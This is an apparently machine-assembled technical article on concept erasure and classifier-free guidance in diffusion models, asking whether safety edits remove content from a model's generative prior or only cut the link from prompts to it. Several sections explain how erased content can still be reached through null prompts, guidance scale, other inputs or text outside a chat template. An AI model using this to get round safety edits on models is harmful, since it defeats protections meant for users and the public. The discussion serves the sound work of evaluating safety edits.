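# Safety edits to prompt conditioning versus the underlying generative prior

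## How generative models learn a distribution and take instructions

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, text or other data resembling the examples its developers trained it on. Those examples usually come from the open web and include material that the developers do not want the model to reproduce, such as sexual images, the styles of living artists or instructions for causing harm. Retraining a large model without that material is expensive, so developers often modify the trained model instead. Some of these safety edits change how the model responds to a prompt, the text a user writes to request an output, while others change the range of outputs the model has learned to produce.

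Van Gogh's style is a standard example. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose code and weights (the learned numbers that fix its behaviour) are public. They fine-tuned the model, training it a little further, until prompts with the painter's name no longer produced pictures in his style. In one version of the method, they adjusted only the layers through which the prompt affects the image. The style then disappeared specifically when a prompt named him, with little effect on other painters' styles. The style is gone for someone typing prompts, but the model may have lost the ability to make such pictures, or it may have kept the ability and lost only the link from the name to it.

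In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) ask whether erasure removes a model's knowledge of a concept or makes the model avoid the concept without removing that knowledge. The same question applies to a chatbot that refuses a request. It matters for safety because many users control more than the wording of a prompt. Stable Diffusion's first release included a filter for explicit images, but anyone could switch it off because the code was public. Gandikota and colleagues changed the weights to close that gap. But a person who has the weights also controls the network's inputs, and can omit the prompt or start from a partly finished image. If an edit has only cut the link from the prompt to the content, some of these other inputs may still produce the content. Removing the content itself would protect against more of them, but it could damage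 related abilities that people want to keep. On a hosted service that accepts only typed prompts, cutting the link might be enough.

### Learning a distribution

A probability distribution says how likely each possible outcome is. For a die it is a list of six numbers. For images the outcomes are all possible arrangements of pixels, nearly all of which look like static. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe generative modelling as an attempt to copy an unknown distribution from samples. The developer treats each training example x as a random draw from that distribution, and fits a network whose own distribution, p(x), comes as close to it as possible. Generating an image then means drawing a sample from p(x). (For continuous data such as images p(x) is strictly a probability density, but the difference does not matter here.)

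Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit the network, adjusts the weights to raise the average of log p(x) over the training examples. Language models optimise this average directly, and the standard diffusion objective derives from a bound on it. The penalty is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any training example, so training pushes the model to give some probability to everything in the data, including any unsafe content.

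A user with a prompt c wants a sample from the conditional distribution p(x | c), the probability of x given c. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | c) = p(x) · p(c | x) / p(c)

The formula weights each image's ordinary probability by how well the prompt fits the image. Pictures in Van Gogh's style make up a tiny share of p(x) and a very large share of p(x | "a painting by Van Gogh"). An editor could make them rare under that prompt either by lowering p(c | x), the fit between those pictures and the name, or by lowering p(x) for the pictures themselves until images that fit the prompt less well replace them.

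The generative prior, p(x), is the distribution of outputs a model has learned apart from any particular prompt. The conditioning pathway consists of the parts of the model and its input through which a prompt or instruction changes the output. Diffusion textbooks, including that of Lai and colleagues, also use "prior" in a different sense, for the random noise from which sampling starts.

### From noise to an image

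Computing p(x) directly for images is impractical because probabilities must sum to one over all possible images, and that sum is infeasible to compute. Diffusion models avoid this problem by learning to remove noise.

The first half of the process involves no learning. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes it as a chain of small steps, each of which shrinks the image's values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve), until no trace of the original remains. Because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, one formula gives the state after any number of steps t:

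xₜ = aₜ x₀ + σₜ ε

Here x₀ is the clean image and ε is freshly sampled noise. The numbers aₜ and σₜ follow a fixed schedule in which aₜ falls towards zero as t grows, leaving mostly noise.

The network then receives the noisy image xₜ and the step t, and predicts ε. Its training loss is the squared error ‖ε̂(xₜ, t) − ε‖², averaged over images, steps and draws of noise, where ε̂ is the prediction. The network cannot predict ε exactly, because many different clean images could have led to the same noisy one. The prediction that minimizes the loss is the average of all the noise values that could have produced xₜ, weighted by their probability given xₜ. That average depends on which clean images are common and which are rare, so a network that denoises well must have learned the distribution of its training images, even though it isn't trained to output probabilities.

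To generate a picture, the sampler runs the process backwards. It starts from pure random noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts part of that estimate, usually adds a small amount of fresh noise, and repeats. Different starting noise produces a different picture. The original procedure typically took 1,000 steps, but later samplers need far fewer. Lai and colleagues explain that early steps settle the overall layout and later ones fill in detail.

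There is a second way to read the same network. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-probability, ∇ₓ log p(x), which at every point gives the direction in which probability rises fastest. If pₜ is the distribution of images after t steps of noising, then

∇ log pₜ(xₜ) = − E[ε | xₜ] / σₜ

where E[ε | xₜ] is exactly the average that the ideal noise predictor outputs. Up to a sign and a scale, then, predicting the noise in an image and finding the direction towards more probable images are one task; *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) calls them two descriptions of the same information. The score also determines the distribution completely. Its slopes fix the shape of the landscape, and the requirement that probabilities total one fixes the height. This is what allows researchers to treat an edit to a network's weights as an edit to a distribution: whatever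 changes the noise predictions changes which images are likely.

Many recent image models use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that moves noise to data along a chosen path. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (Lipman, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) treats diffusion as one type of flow matching. The distinction between prior and conditional is the same in both.

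### How the prompt reaches the image

To make the model follow text, developers train it on captioned images and give the network each caption as an additional input, so its prediction becomes ε̂(xₜ, t, c). The loss stays the same. At generation time, the network receives the prompt at every denoising step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that changing either the prompt or the starting noise while keeping the other fixed produces a different image.

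The caption first goes through a text encoder, a separate network that turns it into a sequence of vectors. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion. Their model does its denoising on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end, and it takes in the encoded text through cross-attention. At several depths of the denoising network, each location in the image produces a query vector, and each piece of the prompt produces a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares the query with every key and converts the matches into weights that sum to one. It then passes the location a weighted average of the values:

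softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the image, the keys K and values V come from the text, and d is the length of the vectors. The original Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives information about the prompt only through this cross-attention.

Gandikota and colleagues call the cross-attention weights "a gateway to the prompt" and illustrate this with two similar pictures of cars made from different prompts. Cross-attention contributed to the car only where the prompt contained the word "car". Self-attention, in which image locations exchange information with one another, contributed to the car's features in both pictures. This is only one pair of pictures, but it suggests that drawing a thing and connecting it to its name depend partly on different weights. If so, an edit can affect one without the other.

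Image models also need to handle a missing prompt. During training, developers randomly replace some captions with a null prompt, commonly the empty string, so that one network learns both p(x | c) and p(x). The share replaced is typically about a tenth, according to Lai and colleagues. The null prompt passes through the same layers as any other text, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes as a unified treatment of conditional and unconditional denoising. Generating with the null prompt is called unconditional sampling. Ordinary prompted generation usually also uses the null prompt, because classifier-free guidance combines the predictions with and without the prompt to make the image follow the text more closely.

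An empty string passes through the same text encoder and cross-attention layers as any other prompt, so an edit to cross-attention can also change the "unconditional" prediction. Bayes' rule relates p(x) and p(x | c) as long as both describe the same distribution, but it does not keep the network's two predictions consistent after an edit. The network computes them from different inputs, so fine-tuning can in principle change the output for "Van Gogh" a lot while barely changing the output for the empty string. Whether this happens in a given model has to be measured.

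This separate entry point for text belongs mostly to older models. Stable Diffusion's denoiser was a U-Net, a convolutional network with added attention layers. Modern systems have largely moved to transformers in which text and image share a single attention operation, as *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes. In this joint attention, every piece of text attends to every piece of the image and vice versa, and the network updates both from layer to layer, according to *Generative Models* (2026). Text encoders have also grown. *SeFi-Image* (2026), for example, uses a full language model as its encoder. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still finds a conditioning pathway in the part of the joint attention where image queries meet text keys. But that part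 is no longer a separate layer, and the representation of the prompt changes along with the image, so it is harder to edit only the handling of prompts.

### Text, instructions and the chat format

A language model learns a distribution over text, and builds it up one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

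p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The network takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. Software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Most systems adjust the probabilities before drawing, for instance with a temperature setting that raises the probability of either likely or unlikely tokens. Training uses the same prediction step on trillions of tokens of existing text, and changes the weights whenever the network gave the actual next token too low a probability.

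The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Agents* that such a model continues an instruction as text instead of carrying it out. Given a question, it may add three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. It also reproduces the patterns of its training data, including the false and abusive ones.

Prior and conditioning are much less clearly separated in a language model than in an image model. The prompt is the beginning of the document, and the same weights process it and produce what follows, with no encoder or attention layer dedicated to the prompt. The nearest equivalent of the null prompt is to have the model generate text from nothing, or from only the marker that opens a document.

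Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Early systems used roughly 13,000 examples written by people, and by Barolo's account modern ones often use millions, some of them synthetic. Next, people or other AI systems compare several responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses by how much people would like them. They then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable, while limiting how far the model drifts from where it began. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on the comparisons without a reward model. For mathematics and code, developers can also reward answers that pass a program's check.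 When the examples and comparisons favour declining harmful requests, the model learns to refuse them through the same training.

This training uses a chat template, a set of special tokens and role labels that mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the model's reply should start. Chat software adds the template automatically, so most users never see it. The model learns to answer and refuse almost entirely within this format, and the training objective mostly scores text that has it. But full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights, including those that process ordinary prose without a template. The objective therefore does not determine how far the new behaviour extends beyond the chat format, or how much of the base model's distribution remains when the template is missing.

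## Classifier-free guidance and its unconditional half

Classifier-free guidance uses the null prompt at every denoising step, so the unconditional prediction affects nearly every prompted image. An edit that changes the unconditional prediction can change the images users get even if the prompted prediction stays the same.

### Guidance with a classifier

Suppose a developer has a diffusion model that takes no prompt, and wants pictures of dogs from it. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule, and then the gradient with respect to the noisy image xₜ, gives

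∇ log pₜ(xₜ | c) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log pₜ(c | xₜ)

The term for p(c) drops out because it doesn't depend on the image. The first term on the right is the unconditional score, which the model already supplies. The second is the direction in which the image becomes easier to recognise as a c, and a classifier can supply that. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, trained classifiers on noisy versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At each step they added the classifier's gradient to the diffusion model's score. In terms of predicted noise, the sampler uses

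ε̂(xₜ) − s σₜ ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

where s multiplies the gradient. Bayes' rule corresponds to s = 1, but that setting worked badly. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% of belonging to the requested class, yet they did not look like members of it. At s = 10 they did. To measure quality, the researchers used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. The FID was 26.2 with no guidance, 33.0 at s = 1 and 12.0 at s = 10. Variety suffered: recall, a measure of how much of the real data's range the samples cover, fell from 0.63 without guidance to 0.44 at s = 10.

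Multiplying the gradient by s is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power s, so the sampler targets p(x) · p(c | x)ˢ instead of p(x) · p(c | x). When s is above 1, this favours images the classifier scores as most typical of the class over unusual ones.

Splitting the conditional score into two terms assumes that the noising process treats an image the same way whatever its label. Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, doubted that this always holds. They trained a conditional model on one-dimensional data, then trained an unconditional model and a classifier on the same data. The two versions produced different samples from the same starting noise. But developers choose a noising process that ignores labels, so the identity is exact for the true distributions, and the gap that Zhao and Schwing measured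 must come from errors in the trained networks and from the sampler's finite steps. Such a gap can be large in practice. Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional model had an FID of 10.9 without guidance, while their unconditional model guided at s = 1, which should in theory have matched it, had an FID of 33.0.

### Replacing the classifier with a null prompt

Classifier guidance needs a second network, a classifier trained on noisy images, so an off-the-shelf classifier won't do. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) also worried that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, which changes an image to fool a classifier without making the image any better. The usual quality metrics also rely on an image classifier, so good scores might partly reflect this kind of fooling.

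Their solution was to use Bayes' rule in the other direction. Rearranging the equation above gives

∇ log pₜ(c | xₜ) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ | c) − ∇ log pₜ(xₜ)

A model that has both scores therefore contains an implicit classifier. Substituting this difference for the classifier's gradient, and converting scores to noise predictions, gives the rule for classifier-free guidance:

ε̃ = ε̂(∅) + s [ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅)]

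Here ∅ is the null prompt, and both predictions use the same xₜ and t. One network makes both predictions, because its training replaced some captions with ∅. Ho and Salimans tried dropping the condition 10%, 20% and 50% of the time. Rates of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 50% was consistently worse, so they concluded that the unconditional task needs only a small part of the model's capacity.

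Ho and Salimans wrote the rule as (1 + w) ε̂(c) − w ε̂(∅). Multiplying out the version above gives s ε̂(c) − (s − 1) ε̂(∅), so s = 1 + w. Their w measures the guidance added to a model that is already conditional. Both conventions are still in use, so a guidance strength of 1 means no guidance if it refers to s, but is equivalent to s = 2 if it refers to w.

At s = 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, and at s = 1 it follows the conditional prediction. Above 1 it extrapolates past the conditional prediction and away from the unconditional one, which now has a negative weight. Ho and Salimans explain the effect as raising the conditional likelihood of the sample while lowering its unconditional likelihood.

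On 64×64 ImageNet images, the best FID was 1.55, at s = 1.1, and it worsened to 26.2 by s = 5. Over the same range, the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently, rose from 66 to 260. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* reports that a later model, the early diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2, benefited from somewhat more guidance, improving from an FID of 9.62 unguided to 2.27 at s = 1.5. Guidance slows sampling because the network runs twice per step.

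In *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that training with randomly dropped conditions can recover the conditional distribution at close to the best rate any method could achieve for a given amount of data. The sampler they analysed uses only the conditional score (s = 1), so their guarantee does not cover the extrapolation that makes guided images look good.

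### A worked example

Suppose a model can produce only three kinds of picture. Without a prompt it gives a dog with probability 0.2, a cat with 0.3 and a tree with 0.5. Given the prompt "dog" it gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The usual reading of guidance is that it samples from

p(x | c)ˢ · p(x)¹⁻ˢ

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the same target as p(x) · p(c | x)ˢ, with the classifier rewritten as the ratio p(x | c) / p(x). For s = 2 the formula becomes p(x | c)² / p(x). The dog's weight is 0.64 / 0.2 = 3.2, the cat's is 0.01 / 0.3 ≈ 0.033 and the tree's is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 3.253, gives the third column of probabilities below.

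| | s = 0 (no prompt) | s = 1 (prompt only) | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.984 | 0.999 |
| Cat | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Tree | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

Raising the guidance scale s from 1 to 2 cuts the share of wrong pictures from one in five to about one in sixty. This makes guidance useful to people whose models follow prompts only loosely.

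The cat and the tree are equally likely under the prompt, but at s = 2 the cat is more likely because it is less likely without the prompt. Guidance divides by the unconditional probability, so it penalises what the model tends to produce without a prompt. The dog also gains, since it is rare without a prompt and common with one. An edit that changed only the unprompted column would therefore change the guided columns too, and not always in the direction the editor wanted.

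### Why the reweighting is only an interpretation

The calculation is exact for a list of three probabilities. For a diffusion model it is only an approximation, for two separate reasons.

A true score is the gradient of a log-density, so the rises and falls in log-density along any closed loop cancel out. A neural network that outputs a vector at every point has no such constraint, and its outputs may not be the gradient of any function. Ho and Salimans point out that the difference ε̂(c) − ε̂(∅) therefore need not be the gradient of any classifier, even though an implicit classifier inspired the method.

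The other problem remains even with perfect networks. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) explains that the guided prediction at each noise level t corresponds to a tilted distribution, pₜ(xₜ | c)ˢ · pₜ(xₜ)¹⁻ˢ. But a diffusion sampler passes through all the levels in turn, and it is only certain to end at the intended distribution if the distribution at each level is a noised version of the same clean distribution. The tilted distributions don't meet this condition, because adding noise to the conditional and unconditional distributions and then tilting gives a different result from tilting first and then adding noise.

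In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) solved a simple case exactly. The data are single numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, with variance 2 without the condition and 1 with it. They compared two standard samplers, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, and DDIM, which adds none and so always turns the same starting noise into the same output. Without guidance the two produce the same distribution. At s = 2, their formulas give a variance of 0.67 for the tilted distribution, 0.58 for guided DDPM and 0.50 for guided DDIM. At s = 8 the three values are 0.22, 0.13 and 0.008, so guided DDIM has lost almost all its variety while the tilted distribution still has a good deal. In a second example, with two clusters, both samplers also misplaced the centre of the distribution.

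They also explained that, in the limit of very small steps, each step of guided DDPM instead combines a denoising step towards the ordinary conditional distribution with a step of Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics moves a sample slightly towards higher probability under a chosen distribution and adds some noise. Here that distribution is the tilted one, with a strength of 2s − 1 instead of s, so the Langevin step sharpens the result.

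For deterministic samplers such as DDIM, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the distribution that guidance does produce. Up to a constant, it is

p(x | c)ˢ · p(x)¹⁻ˢ · exp( −½ s(s − 1) ∫ g(t)² ‖∇ log pₜ(xₜ | c) − ∇ log pₜ(xₜ)‖² dt )

The first two factors are the familiar tilt. The integral runs along the path from noise to the finished image x, and g(t) is how fast the noising process adds noise at time t. The correction lowers the probability of any image whose path crosses regions where the prompted and unprompted scores differ greatly. It vanishes at s = 0 and s = 1, so ordinary sampling doesn't have this problem. In a toy model with exactly known scores, DDIM samples closely matched the formula.

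### What guidance does to the images

Since guidance doesn't sample from its supposed target distribution, its benefits need another explanation. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) observes that practitioners who set the scale above 1 want convincing pictures rather than exact samples from the conditional distribution.

Zhao and Schwing suggest that guidance improves the average image by steering samples away from regions where the classes are hard to tell apart, which models learn poorly. They trained models on two narrow clusters of points centred at −1 and +1 and plotted each sample's path through the denoising steps. In a plain conditional model, the paths were nearly straight. Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance both bent them away from the midpoint, where a classifier can't tell the two classes apart, and stronger guidance bent them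 further. With classifier guidance, the outcome depended mostly on the quality of the classifier. At a scale of 1, a simple linear classifier sent a noticeable share of samples to the wrong cluster. These plots come from one-dimensional data, and the experiments on real images support the idea only indirectly, because they test a correction step based on it.

In the most recent analysis of the unconditional half, *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that the prompt seems to add detail that a trained model's unconditional distribution lacks, because samples made without a prompt are much worse than prompted ones. This reverses the usual picture, in which the unconditional distribution contains every kind of image in full detail and the prompt selects one part of it. They therefore represent the unconditional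 distribution as a single Gaussian and the conditional distribution as several distinct clusters around its centre, and solve for the guided result. In this model, guidance exaggerates the features that set each cluster apart from the unconditional average. It also pulls samples towards a single central image, the one the sampler would reach from a starting noise of zero. This pull is limited, so some variety survives even at very high guidance scales.

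Pfrommer and colleagues checked both predictions on real image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer FLUX-Klein-9B. For one test, they chose prompts whose unguided results split about evenly between two versions, such as an animal facing left or right. As s rose, the version that matched the central image took a growing share, but the other did not disappear. The mathematical model assumes that the unconditional distribution is no more spread out than each cluster of the conditional one, an assumption they call unrealistic.

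If this account of the unconditional half is right, an empty prompt gives a poor view of what a model has learned. Content that never appears recognisably in unprompted samples may still appear clearly in prompted ones. A test that samples an edited model with no prompt therefore needs unprompted samples from the unedited model for comparison.

### Negative prompts

Nothing in the guidance rule requires the subtracted prediction to come from an empty prompt. Many image generators let the user enter a negative prompt, n, which describes what should not appear. The software puts it where the null prompt would go:

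ε̃ = ε̂(n) + s [ε̂(c) − ε̂(n)]

The sampler now moves away from n instead of from the model's general output. Jiang and Ma's formula allows any reference distribution in place of p(x), so the same analysis applies with p(x | n).

In the three-picture model, suppose the prompt "animal" gives a dog with probability 0.45, a cat with 0.45 and a tree with 0.10. Ordinary guidance at s = 2 gives the cat a probability of about 0.40. Now suppose the user adds the negative prompt "cat", which on its own would give the dog 0.1, the cat 0.8 and the tree 0.1. The cat's weight becomes 0.45² / 0.8 ≈ 0.25, and the dog's becomes 0.45² / 0.1 ≈ 2.03. After rescaling, the cat's probability is about 0.11.

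The negative prompt makes cats much rarer but does not eliminate them, and because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, removing it brings the cats back. A negative prompt also depends on the model having learned the unwanted concept, since ε̂(n) has to point towards cats for the sampler to move away from them. At s = 1 it has no effect, because the two ε̂(n) terms cancel. Some erasure methods make a similar subtraction permanent by fine-tuning a model to reproduce it.

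The null prompt can also be replaced with a random condition unrelated to the image, such as a randomly chosen class label, as in *No Training, No Problem* (Sadat, Kansy and colleagues, 2024). Sadat and colleagues argue that an unrelated condition carries no information about the image, so the implicit classifier's gradient is zero and only the unconditional score remains. This can only be approximate, since a network given the label "goldfish" still predicts noise for goldfish, and they accept that its prediction will not exactly match the unconditional one. Even so, across several models the images were almost identical to those from standard guidance. A model can therefore benefit from guidance without any training on a null prompt, and for such a model the empty prompt is not a meaningful way to sample the prior.

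### Models with guidance built in

Running the network twice per step takes a lot of computation, so developers often train a second network that needs only one pass. Pfrommer and colleagues describe this practice, known as guidance distillation, as routine, and trace it to Meng and colleagues' 2023 paper *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*. The new network, the student, receives the noisy image, the step, the prompt and the guidance scale s. It learns to match the combined prediction ε̃ that the original model, the teacher, produces from its two passes. The user can still choose s at generation time, but the sampler no longer computes or subtracts a separate unconditional prediction.

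The student also reproduces the side effects of guidance, including the pull towards a central image. Ordinary negative prompts stop working because the student has no null branch for them to replace.

The prior also becomes harder to examine after distillation. When the prompt is empty, c and ∅ are the same, so the bracket in the guidance rule is zero and the teacher's combined prediction equals its unconditional one at every value of s. A student trained on enough empty prompts would reproduce that prediction. If the student was trained only on real captions, its response to an empty prompt is an extrapolation and might be poor evidence of what the teacher had learned.

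### Guidance on token probabilities

Guidance carries over to text with little change. Pfrommer and colleagues credit Sanchez and colleagues' 2023 paper *Stay on Topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* with showing that it makes language models follow their prompts more closely. The model predicts the next token twice, once from the prompt and the text written so far, and once from that text with the prompt removed. The software then combines the logarithms of the two sets of probabilities:

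log p̃(x) = log p(x | ∅) + s [log p(x | c) − log p(x | ∅)] + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. No special training with dropped prompts is necessary, since a language model can already continue a text from any starting point. A negative prompt can take the place of the missing one, just as it can for images.

For a single token the reweighting is exact, and the complications about noise levels don't arise. If "dog", "cat" and "tree" were the only possible next tokens, with the probabilities in the table, guidance at s = 2 would give "dog" a probability of 98.4%.

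Ideal guidance would reweight complete texts, but the software rescales the probabilities at every token. Each rescaling divides by a total, Z, which depends on the text so far. Z equals 1 where the prompted and unprompted predictions agree and grows as they diverge, reaching 3.253 in the three-word example. A passage with many points of strong disagreement therefore ends up less likely than it would be under the ideal reweighting. For images, Jiang and Ma's correction similarly penalises paths along which the two scores disagree.

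Later language models have built guidance into their training. *Cola2* (Guo, Zhao et al., 2026) presents a model that first generates a compressed numerical plan for a block of text and then fills in the words with a second network. During training, the second network sometimes receives the correct plan, sometimes a noisy one and sometimes none. At generation time, classifier-free guidance adjusts how closely the words follow the plan. The "unconditional" half drops the plan for the current block but keeps the preceding text, including the user's prompt. It therefore still depends on the prompt, and sampling from it would not reveal the model's prior.

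## What separates a conditioning edit from a prior edit

When asked for a dog, an image model edited not to draw one usually produces a clean, plausible picture of something else. Lu and colleagues point out that this proves little, because an unedited diffusion model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters. Finding out whether the edited model has lost the ability to draw dogs, or only the link between that ability and the word, requires comparing it with the original model on inputs other than "dog".

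### What each edit changes

The inputs fall into three groups: the prompts an editor targets, all other prompts, and the null prompt ∅. Here p₀ is the model's distribution before the edit, p₁ is its distribution afterwards, and D is the set of images showing the unwanted content. Any successful edit lowers the probability of D under the targeted prompts.

A conditioning edit changes the model's outputs for certain prompts and leaves its unprompted distribution unchanged, so p₁(x | ∅) = p₀(x | ∅). Ideally, it also leaves outputs for untargeted prompts unchanged. If the original model often put a dog into "a busy park", the edited model does so just as often.

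A prior edit lowers the probability of the content D for every prompt c that used to produce it with any noticeable frequency, and also for the empty prompt ∅. In all these cases, p₁(D | c) is below p₀(D | c). If D is dogs, for example, a prompt for a park produces them less often after the edit.

Both definitions concern a model's outputs, not its weights or layers. Real edits only approximate them, and some fall in between, such as an edit that removes the dogs from the park scene but only halves the number of dogs in unprompted samples.

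Most definitions of concept erasure leave out the null prompt. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) requires that the edited model not produce the content under any target prompt and still be able to generate a set of other concepts. *SELECT* (2025) describes erasure as redirecting prompts for the target so that the model behaves as it does for some other concept, the anchor, while everything else stays the same. A pure conditioning edit can satisfy both definitions. If the null prompt is among the things to preserve, they even require the edit to leave unprompted generation unchanged.

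*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines forgetting more explicitly, as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", to preserve as much of the model's generative ability as possible. Under this definition, a model can forget a celebrity and still be able to draw him. Yet the paper rejects the simplest edit of this kind, deleting the name from the model's vocabulary, because a user could recover the person through a different input, so the model has not really forgotten anything. That objection could apply to any edit that only meets the paper's definition.

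### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two conceptual models of how an erasure method might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the way the prompt steers generation, but the model can still produce the concept. In destruction-based removal, the edit "reduces the unconditional likelihood of the target concept while keeping guidance intact". If dogs are erased this way, a prompt for a dog still steers generation towards dogs, but the model is no longer likely to produce pictures of them.

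Prior edits and conditioning edits should lead to different replacements for a removed concept. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a prompt c is proportional to p(x) · p(c | x). If an edit removes dogs from p(x) but leaves p(c | x) unchanged, the most probable remaining images are common ones that still fit the word "dog" fairly well. The model should therefore consistently produce a similar concept, perhaps another four-legged animal. If the edit instead flattens p(c | x), so that the word no longer favours any image over another, only p(x) determines the output, and the replacements should be as varied as the model's unprompted images.

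*Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, calls the consistent replacement a "memory sink" and describes avoidance as moving the prompt's pointer to the null distribution. To check whether erasure had created these sinks, the researchers searched for a text vector that would make the original model produce the same replacement, and found that the model could already make such images.

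In Lu and colleagues' experiments, two methods that directly lower a concept's likelihood tended to settle on one replacement, while the methods they class as avoidance gave more varied ones. But a consistent replacement is weak evidence that an edit has lowered the concept's likelihood. An edit that redirects "dog" to the anchor "cat" will produce cats every time without making dogs any less likely elsewhere. Lu and colleagues accept that avoidance can yield consistent replacements, and say that their dichotomy between avoidance and removal is "not absolute", since several methods resembled removal under some tests and avoidance under others.

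### The three-picture model after editing

In the three-picture model, the probabilities of a dog, a cat and a tree were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without a prompt, and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 with the prompt "dog".

One possible edit maps "dog" to the null distribution, so that the word has no effect. The prompt then produces a dog 20% of the time, the same rate as with no prompt. This edit would nearly eliminate a painter's style that is rare in unprompted output, but it does much less to reduce common content.

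A stronger edit steers away from dogs. Gandikota and colleagues derive their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from the target

p₁(x) ∝ p₀(x) / p₀(c | x)^η

where c is the concept to erase and η sets the strength. By Bayes' rule p₀(c | x) is proportional to p₀(x | c) / p₀(x), so at η = 1 the target becomes p₀(x)² / p₀(x | c). The dog's weight is 0.2² / 0.8 = 0.05, the cat's is 0.3² / 0.1 = 0.9 and the tree's is 0.5² / 0.1 = 2.5. Dividing by their sum, 3.45, gives the dog a probability of about 1.4%.

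The left side of that formula, p₁(x), contains no prompt. If training followed the formula as written, unprompted dogs would also fall to 1.4% and ESD would be a prior edit. But the training rule applies the steered prediction only to the model's output for the prompt c. *ACE* (2025) likewise describes the method as adding erasure guidance to the conditional prediction for the target concept. If training changes nothing else, sampling without a prompt still produces a dog 20% of the time, as it does after the weaker edit.

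For comparison, a hypothetical prior edit cuts the probability of generating a dog without a prompt from 20% to 0.1%, divides the difference proportionally between cats and trees, and leaves p(c | x) unchanged. The table gives the probability of a dog after each edit, assuming that the original model's other prompts produce dogs 5% of the time on average.

| Edit | "dog", s = 1 | "dog", s = 2 | Other prompts | No prompt |
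|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 98.4% | 5% | 20% |
| "dog" mapped to the null distribution | 20% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Steered away from "dog" | 1.4% | 0.1% | 5% | 20% |
| Dogs made rare in the prior | 1.6% | 19.4% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

At s = 1, the steered edit and the prior edit look almost the same to someone who types "dog". At s = 2, the conditioning edit looks much better. Guidance pushes the output further from the null distribution in whatever direction the prompt points, and the steered prompt now points away from dogs. After the prior edit the prompt still points towards them. Each extra unit of guidance scale multiplies the odds of a dog over a cat by 12, so guidance undoes much of the reduction. A prior edit that keeps guidance intact therefore has to cut the unprompted probability far more than a test at s = 1 would suggest. (A real network that had lost the ability to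 draw dogs could not regain it through reweighting, so the toy model probably overstates this effect.)

Anyone who judged these edits only by typing "dog" at an ordinary guidance scale would choose the one that leaves the prior untouched.

### Why the two predictions can disagree

For a single distribution over pictures and prompts, the unprompted distribution is the average of the prompted ones, weighted by how common each prompt is:

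p(x) = Σ p(c) · p(x | c)

If "dog" makes up 20% of prompts, the original model's average probability of a dog is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20, which matches the unprompted figure. After the steered edit, the average falls to 0.2 × 0.014 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 4.3%. The null branch still gives 20%, so the edited model's prompted and unprompted outputs cannot both come from a single distribution.

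The model's predictions for a text prompt and for the null prompt agree only because it learns both from the same images. Ho and Salimans note that separate networks could learn the two predictions, and that they used one only because it was simpler. An edit that trains the model only on the prompt "dog" does not train the null-prompt prediction to match.

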